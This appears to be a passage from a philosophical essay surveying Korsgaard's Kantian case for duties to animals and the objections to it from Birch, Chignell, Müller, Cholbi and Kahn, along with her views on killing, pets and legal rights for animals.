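Korsgaard's examples of what is good for us as animals are food, sex, comfort, and freedom from pain and fear. Birch points out that most of these also help us to reason. A starving or terrified person cannot deliberate well, so a rational agent could value food and safety solely because they support reasoning. The value of sex for pleasure is harder to explain this way, but Birch says that a rational agent does not have to regard it as good, and that Kant himself did not. A race like the Vulcans of *Star Trek*, who valued only what supports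 their reasoning, would be austere but still capable of rational action.

Korsgaard anticipated something like this. She says that restricting the presupposition to what is good for autonomous beings "is not driven by the argument," and in the book she adds that it seems arbitrary. Birch finds this reply too weak, because showing that a restriction is arbitrary does not show that a rational agent has to give it up.

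Korsgaard could reply by returning to the garden argument. Even a Vulcan needs some reason to think that keeping his mind in order is worth the trouble, and he needs it before he chooses to do so. If he says that it is good for him, he is relying on the fact that he has a good, as a dog does. But he can also say that it is good for him *as a rational being*, and the garden argument does not rule out that qualification.

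Birch seems right that rational action as such does not commit us to valuing animals. But a person with a mild headache can usually think well enough, and takes an aspirin anyway because the headache hurts. Most people consider that a good reason, so they cannot reply to Korsgaard that they value comfort only as an aid to thinking. Her argument therefore still applies to them, although she wanted one that applied to everyone.

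### "Because it is mine"

Andrew Chignell, another Kantian sympathetic to animals, grants that dogs have a good of their own but sees two ways to resist the argument. One is to say that I treat my good as good absolutely because it is *mine*. Korsgaard's wording comes close to supporting this, since she says that my only reason for doing so is that the end is good for me. If the important word is "me," I can keep treating my good as important without treating a dog's good the same way.

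Korsgaard had discussed this move in a footnote to the lecture. "Mine" refers to a different person depending on who says it, so a principle that depends on it cannot become a universal law. If the move worked, it would eliminate duties to other people as well as to animals. She also asks why anyone else should think my concerns matter just because they are mine, and whose concerns "mine" covers. If it covers only my concerns right now, I have no reason to think my concerns will matter tomorrow.

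This reply is good against an egoist. It also helps with the gap in Hare's test, because a Kantian who accepts duties to other people cannot say that pain matters only when it is his own. He might say that only human pain matters, but then he needs to explain why being human makes the difference.

Chignell's other way out supplies an explanation. Korsgaard concedes that something is not good absolutely merely because it is good for someone. Someone has to treat it as good absolutely, and only rational beings can do that. So perhaps our moral standing comes from this ability to confer value, and not merely from having a good. The point about "mine" does not answer this, because "beings who can confer value" is a general description that covers every rational being and excludes the dog.

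Korsgaard's best answer is that our ability to confer value explains how we can treat relief from pain as good, but not why we do. Someone asked why his headache is worth getting rid of will say that it hurts, not that he is the sort of being who can make things valuable. Similarly, a citizen can vote for a law against murder, but his having a vote is not what makes murder bad.

This answer is persuasive if pain gives us a reason before anyone endorses it, but Korsgaard denies that it does. In the lecture she says that there are no reasons or values until rational beings start valuing things. Chignell can fairly reply that, on this view, the power to create value is an obvious candidate for what makes a being special. Korsgaard has given Kantians a coherent way to include animals and has made it harder to exclude them without explanation. But Chignell has offered an explanation that a Kantian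 could accept, and Korsgaard's argument does not show that it is mistaken.

### Plants and machines

Plants also have a good, so if having a good is what counts, it is not obvious why we should stop at animals. In a footnote near the end of the lecture, Korsgaard admits, "at the risk of being thought a complete lunatic," that she finds the thought of including plants tempting. A drooping plant seems to give us a reason to water it, and we want to cheer on a sapling growing out of bare rock.

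Korsgaard even wonders about machines. People wince when someone breaks a good tool, and not only because tools cost money. We may just be imagining that the tool feels the damage, but she asks what prompts us to imagine this, and suggests that it could be a distant respect for anything organized to do something. She does not insist that we have duties to plants or tools, but if someone showed that her argument implied such duties, she would not take that to refute it. Moral standing might come in degrees or kinds, and perhaps we should treat each thing according to how it can go well or badly.

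Korsgaard's later work draws the boundary more firmly. In 2012, she says that the relevant kind of good depends on a being's own attitudes, such as desires, pleasures and fears, which plants and cars presumably lack. In the book, she says that only beings with conscious selves have this kind of good, and she concludes that we should give moral standing to all sentient beings. This position fits her argument better than the footnote does, because the argument begins with creatures that take something as their end, and plants do not do this.

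The boundary is still hard to apply. Birch notes that Korsgaard uses "animal" to mean a sentient being, so jellyfish and sponges may not count, and he says the sentience of fish and insects is still debated. Korsgaard herself says in the lecture that nature shades gradually from a plant's response to light to full consciousness, with no distinct line.

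## Whether the duties are owed to animals, and what they require

Even if animals are ends in themselves, Kant could still deny that we owe them anything, since they cannot constrain us by their wills.

Promises are the clearest case of such constraint. Korsgaard explains that if I promise to meet you for lunch, I give you my right to decide whether to go, and only you can release me. In effect, we have made a small law together. A dog cannot accept a promise or release anyone from one.

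### Making a law and having a claim under it

In her 2018 book, Korsgaard distinguishes two senses in which I can owe you a duty. You may be the authority who made the law that binds me, or the law may give you a right by its content, whoever made it. We owe duties to other people in both senses, and to animals only in the second.

Like Camenzind, Korsgaard compares animals to Kant's passive citizens in *The Claims of Animals and the Needs of Strangers*. Passive citizens cannot vote on the laws that protect them. Suppose a country lets only men vote, and they pass a law against robbery. A man who robs a woman breaks a law she had no part in making, but he still wrongs her, not just the voters.

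The comparison is imperfect because a woman without a vote, unlike an animal, can understand the law and appeal to it in court, and she could have helped to make it if the men had let her. To include animals, Korsgaard must also claim that a law can give rights to someone who *never could* have taken part in making it. This seems compatible with the idea of a law, but Kant thought the idea of a duty ruled it out.

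### Müller's objection

Müller (2022), in *Korsgaard's Duties towards Animals*, argues that what Korsgaard calls duties to animals are what Kant would have called duties to oneself regarding animals. Korsgaard accepts that one person can make a claim on another only under a law whose authority they both recognize. If I am not French, she says, I cannot give you a reason to do something by telling you that French law demands it, unless we also share some further law, such as one that tells everybody to obey the laws of their own country. Animals share no law with us. Our duties protect them, but only we have the authority that makes those duties binding.

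Korsgaard says that animals "obligate" us by reminding us that we too are creatures for whom things can be good or bad. Müller thinks Kant could have said nearly the same. When a cat hisses, its anxiety helps determine what my duty of sympathy requires at that moment, but the cat is not the source of the duty.

Korsgaard's 2012 paper provides the basis for a reply. Kant bases all moral obligation on autonomy, so even your will can bind me only because my own will commits me to respecting your choices. If my will also commits me to treating every being with interests as an end in itself, then animals can also obligate me "through their natures," although not through their wills.

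This reply weakens Müller's contrast but does not remove it. You can still release me from a promise or consent to an operation, and an animal can do neither. So Müller has classified Korsgaard's duties correctly by Kant's definition. But he goes too far in calling the difference between Kant and Korsgaard semantic. If beating a dog left my sympathy intact, Kant's stated reason for not beating it would no longer apply. Korsgaard's still would, because her reason is what the beating does to the dog. Her reason also makes it natural to say that I wrong the dog. Korsgaard has shown that we can do without Kant's narrower definition of owing, but not that it is mistaken.

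Müller also doubts that these duties can matter as much as our duties to people, as Korsgaard wants them to. If I must treat a pig well only to be consistent with how I regard myself, my reason is like my reason to keep weeding a garden I planted. I let myself down if I give up on the garden, but I should certainly leave it to help someone in need.

This comparison seems unfair to her. Kant also uses consistency to get from my standing to yours, since you regard yourself as an end on the same ground as I do, and nobody concludes that assault is mainly a lapse in consistency. Consistency explains why I have to acknowledge the pig or the stranger, but how serious it is if I don't depends on what I do to them. Müller can answer that other people's authority adds weight to their claims, but it is not obvious that it adds enough to make a person's bruise matter more than a pig's broken leg.

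### Cholbi on animal welfare

Other Kantians have looked for duties to animals without relying on Korsgaard's argument about how we value ourselves. Cholbi (2014), in *A Direct Kantian Duty to Animals*, starts from Kant's division of goods. Kant thinks only a good will is good unconditionally. Everything else, including happiness, is good only if a good will accompanies it, so courage in a murderer is not good. Cholbi argues that animal welfare fits neither category. When a cheetah hunts gazelles and defends its territory, its life is going well, and this doesn't depend on anyone's will, good or bad.

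He concludes that animal welfare is a final good, worth choosing for its own sake, and that we have an imperfect duty to promote it. Like the duty to help other people, this duty leaves us some choice about when and how to act. It rules out making animals suffer for our entertainment and counts against raising them in miserable conditions, but it does not require vegetarianism as such.

It also permits trade-offs that Kantians would never allow between people. We may sterilize animals, or kill some to keep a population in balance, if this makes animals better off overall. If a bear attacks a child, we may shoot the bear, because the child has dignity, which the bear's welfare lacks.

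These results are close to what many people already believe, but Cholbi admits that he has no positive argument for why a good of this kind should bind us. He can say only that moral agents ought to respond appropriately to what is good. It is also unclear whom we owe the duty to, since on his view animals' welfare has value but the animals themselves do not. He replies that somebody must be wronged when we neglect the duty, and that the animals are the only candidates. This reply assumes that every violation of duty wrongs somebody, which Wood's revision denies.

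### Müller's own alternative

In *Kantianism for Animals*, Müller proposes that Kantians give up the idea that duties to others require mutual constraint. In *A New Kantian Approach to Animal Ethics*, a Japanese assessment of the book, Shimizu (2025) explains that Müller reads the Formula of Humanity as describing an autonomous will, not as a rule about whom we should care for. To decide whom we should care for, Müller turns to the two ends that Kant says we have a duty to adopt, our own perfection and the happiness of others, and he counts animals among these others.

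On this account, whom a duty is owed to depends on what the duty is about. I owe you help because the duty is about your happiness, and I owe a dog help for the same reason. This resembles the second of Korsgaard's two senses, which Müller found inadequate. But he applies it to human beings as well, so duties are owed to animals in the same full sense as to people.

Müller has to explain how an animal can pursue happiness, because Kant thought that setting an end takes reason. He replies that animals have "obscure" ends, meaning they are aware of what they are after without having concepts for it. Because their behavior usually serves their health, we can tell from it what would make them happy. He also turns Kant's duty to respect others into a duty to oneself not to look down on them. Animals do nothing morally right or wrong, so we have no grounds for ranking ourselves above them morally.

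Shimizu has two doubts about how Kantian this is. Kant says we must respect others because they have dignity, and he bases dignity on autonomy, so a duty of respect that leaves out dignity may be less Kantian than it looks. Kant also argues that I must help others because I want them to help me when I am in need, and I can will this as a universal law only if I am prepared to help them (6:393). Shimizu thinks this argument assumes that the others are moral equals who could act on the same law, and finds no answer to the problem in the main text of Müller's book.

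The second doubt is more serious, because Müller relies so heavily on the duty to promote happiness. He might answer that we owe help to people who will never be able to help anyone, so the duty cannot depend on what they could do in return. Most of us believe that, but he would still need an argument for the duty that does not start from the help I want for myself.

### Do animals lack reason?

In *Kantian Ethics and our Duties to Nonhuman Animals*, Kahn rejects the claim, accepted in every proposal so far, that animals are not rational. If pigs, cows and chickens are rational, we owe them duties by Kant's own standard, without any revision to his theory.

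Kahn argues that humans and many other animals evolved under similar pressures, have similar brains and often behave similarly. In a well-known series of experiments, dogs that had received inescapable electric shocks later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided. People also learn helplessness, and Kahn finds it hard to see how violations of autonomy could produce it in a being without reason. He adds that we should be suspicious of the belief that animals lack reason, since we benefit from holding it.

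The suspicion is fair, but the evidence does not show reason in Kant's sense. A dog that stops trying to escape has learned that nothing it does makes a difference. Korsgaard would call that intelligence, but it does not show that the dog can ask whether it *should* try. If animals were rational, they would also have duties of their own. Kahn accepts this and says that what those duties required would depend on the animals' natures, so wolves would not necessarily have to stop hunting. Still, it is strange to make a hen's protection depend on whether she can govern herself by moral principles, when her cage seems wrong because she suffers in it.

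### What Korsgaard's account requires

Kant's usual test for treating someone as a mere means is whether she could consent, but this test doesn't work for animals. Korsgaard asks instead whether what we do to an animal is compatible with its good. By this standard she condemns factory farming and invasive research as "naked exercises of power." Denis also condemns factory farming, but for its effects on people.

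Korsgaard does not think that an early death is compatible with an animal's good. She therefore rejects the view that killing an animal painlessly does it no harm if it has had a good life. On that view, a farmer could look after his pigs' interests and still send them to slaughter. Her account of natural good helps to explain why she disagrees. A pig that dies young loses years of eating, rooting around and lying in the sun. It does not have to experience this loss to be harmed by it, because it would have experienced those years. The same reasoning counts against hunting and against raising animals humanely for meat. A man who shoots his old dog because it can no longer work also wrongs the dog, since the rest of its life is good for the dog whether or not the dog is useful to him.

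Korsgaard finds the reply that human interests simply matter more nearly incoherent, because she thinks that whatever has value has it for someone. I can decide that finishing my work matters more than my dinner because both matter to me. But I can't compare a pig's life with the taste of bacon in this way, since the life matters to the pig and the taste matters to me.

This makes it hard to defend eating bacon, but also hard to explain why we should save the child from the bear. Cholbi and Tom Regan each answer the second problem. Regan imagines a lifeboat that will sink unless someone throws out either a dog or one of four people. He says it should be the dog, because death harms a dog less than it harms a person. Korsgaard cannot easily give this answer. She holds that we should not assume human interests always prevail, but this does not settle when they do.

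### Pets and Regan's animal rights

Korsgaard argues that we can use animals and still treat them as ends in themselves. We use people all the time without wronging them, and an animal can live with people, and even work for them, in a way that is good for it. She therefore rejects the legal scholar Gary Francione's view that if animals are ends in themselves, we should stop using them altogether and stop breeding domestic ones, pets included. But she objects to *owning* animals, because an owner may do more or less as he likes with them. She would replace owners with guardians, who would be legally accountable for how they treated the animals in their care.

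Regan's demands are fairly close to Korsgaard's in practice. He called for an end to commercial animal farming, to commercial and sport hunting, and to all use of animals in science. But he based animals' rights on their inherent value, which he thought they share equally with us if they are "subjects of a life," with beliefs, desires and some sense of their own future. Korsgaard thinks we have no insight into such value, in animals or in human beings. She begins instead from what we commit ourselves to when we act. She also includes every animal that can feel, whereas Regan made his case mainly for mammals at least a year old.

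### Legal rights

Korsgaard uses "right" to mean a claim that the law may enforce. It is difficult for a Kantian to grant animals such rights, because Kant thought that we may use force only to protect freedom, and animals do not choose how to live as people do. She replies that freedom also includes not being subject to someone else's arbitrary will, and animals can lack that kind of freedom.

Her argument builds on Kant's account of property, and it goes roughly like this:

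1. I cannot grow beans on a piece of land if you may pull them up and plant wheat whenever I leave, so we need property rights.
2. We can divide up the Earth by agreement only if it was rightfully ours to divide.
3. Locke thought it was ours because God gave it to us. Kant thought that each of us has a right to be wherever "nature or chance" has placed us.
4. But the other animals are also here, and they do nothing wrong by being here.
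5. So they too are among the rightful possessors of the Earth, and we may not treat them as part of the property.

If we reject the idea of common possession, she says, then nobody gave us the animals either, and we hold them by power alone.

The fourth step needs another premise, because an oak is also here and doing nothing wrong, and Korsgaard does not give rights to oaks. She adds that animals have lives and interests of their own, so the argument depends on sentience as well as on being here. A critic who thinks only rational beings can have a rightful place on the Earth will therefore resist it much as he resisted the moral argument.

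Animals hold these rights against humanity as a whole, because humanity has collectively taken control of the world they live in, so a wildebeest has no right against a lion. Korsgaard compares the rights of animals to a starving person's right to get food from somebody, even if no particular individual owes it to him. Since people took over the Earth gradually, with nobody in charge, she does not blame our ancestors for wearing furs, or poor farmers today for keeping livestock.

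Korsgaard wants substantial legal changes. In the United States, nobody can sue in an animal's own name to enforce the laws that protect it, and the federal Animal Welfare Act exempts farm animals and laboratory rats and mice. Korsgaard proposes a third legal category for animals, between persons and property. She would not make them legal persons, because she thinks persons have further rights that protect their autonomy.

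### Duties we cannot fully meet

A critic may argue that we cannot have a duty to treat all animals as ends in themselves, because we cannot avoid harming animals. Even vegetarians cause animal deaths, since tractors crush mice and voles in the fields, and birds fly into wind turbines and windows. The objection relies on a principle Kantians usually accept, that "ought" implies "can," meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

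Korsgaard admits that we cannot bring the interests of all animals into harmony, since some live by eating others. But the right she attributes to animals is only that we use our power over them "as far as possible" in ways consistent with their good. On this view, "ought implies can" limits the duty without canceling it. A farmer who cannot plow without killing some voles still has a duty to use a method that kills fewer, and his inability to spare them all has no bearing on whether he may keep hens in cages.
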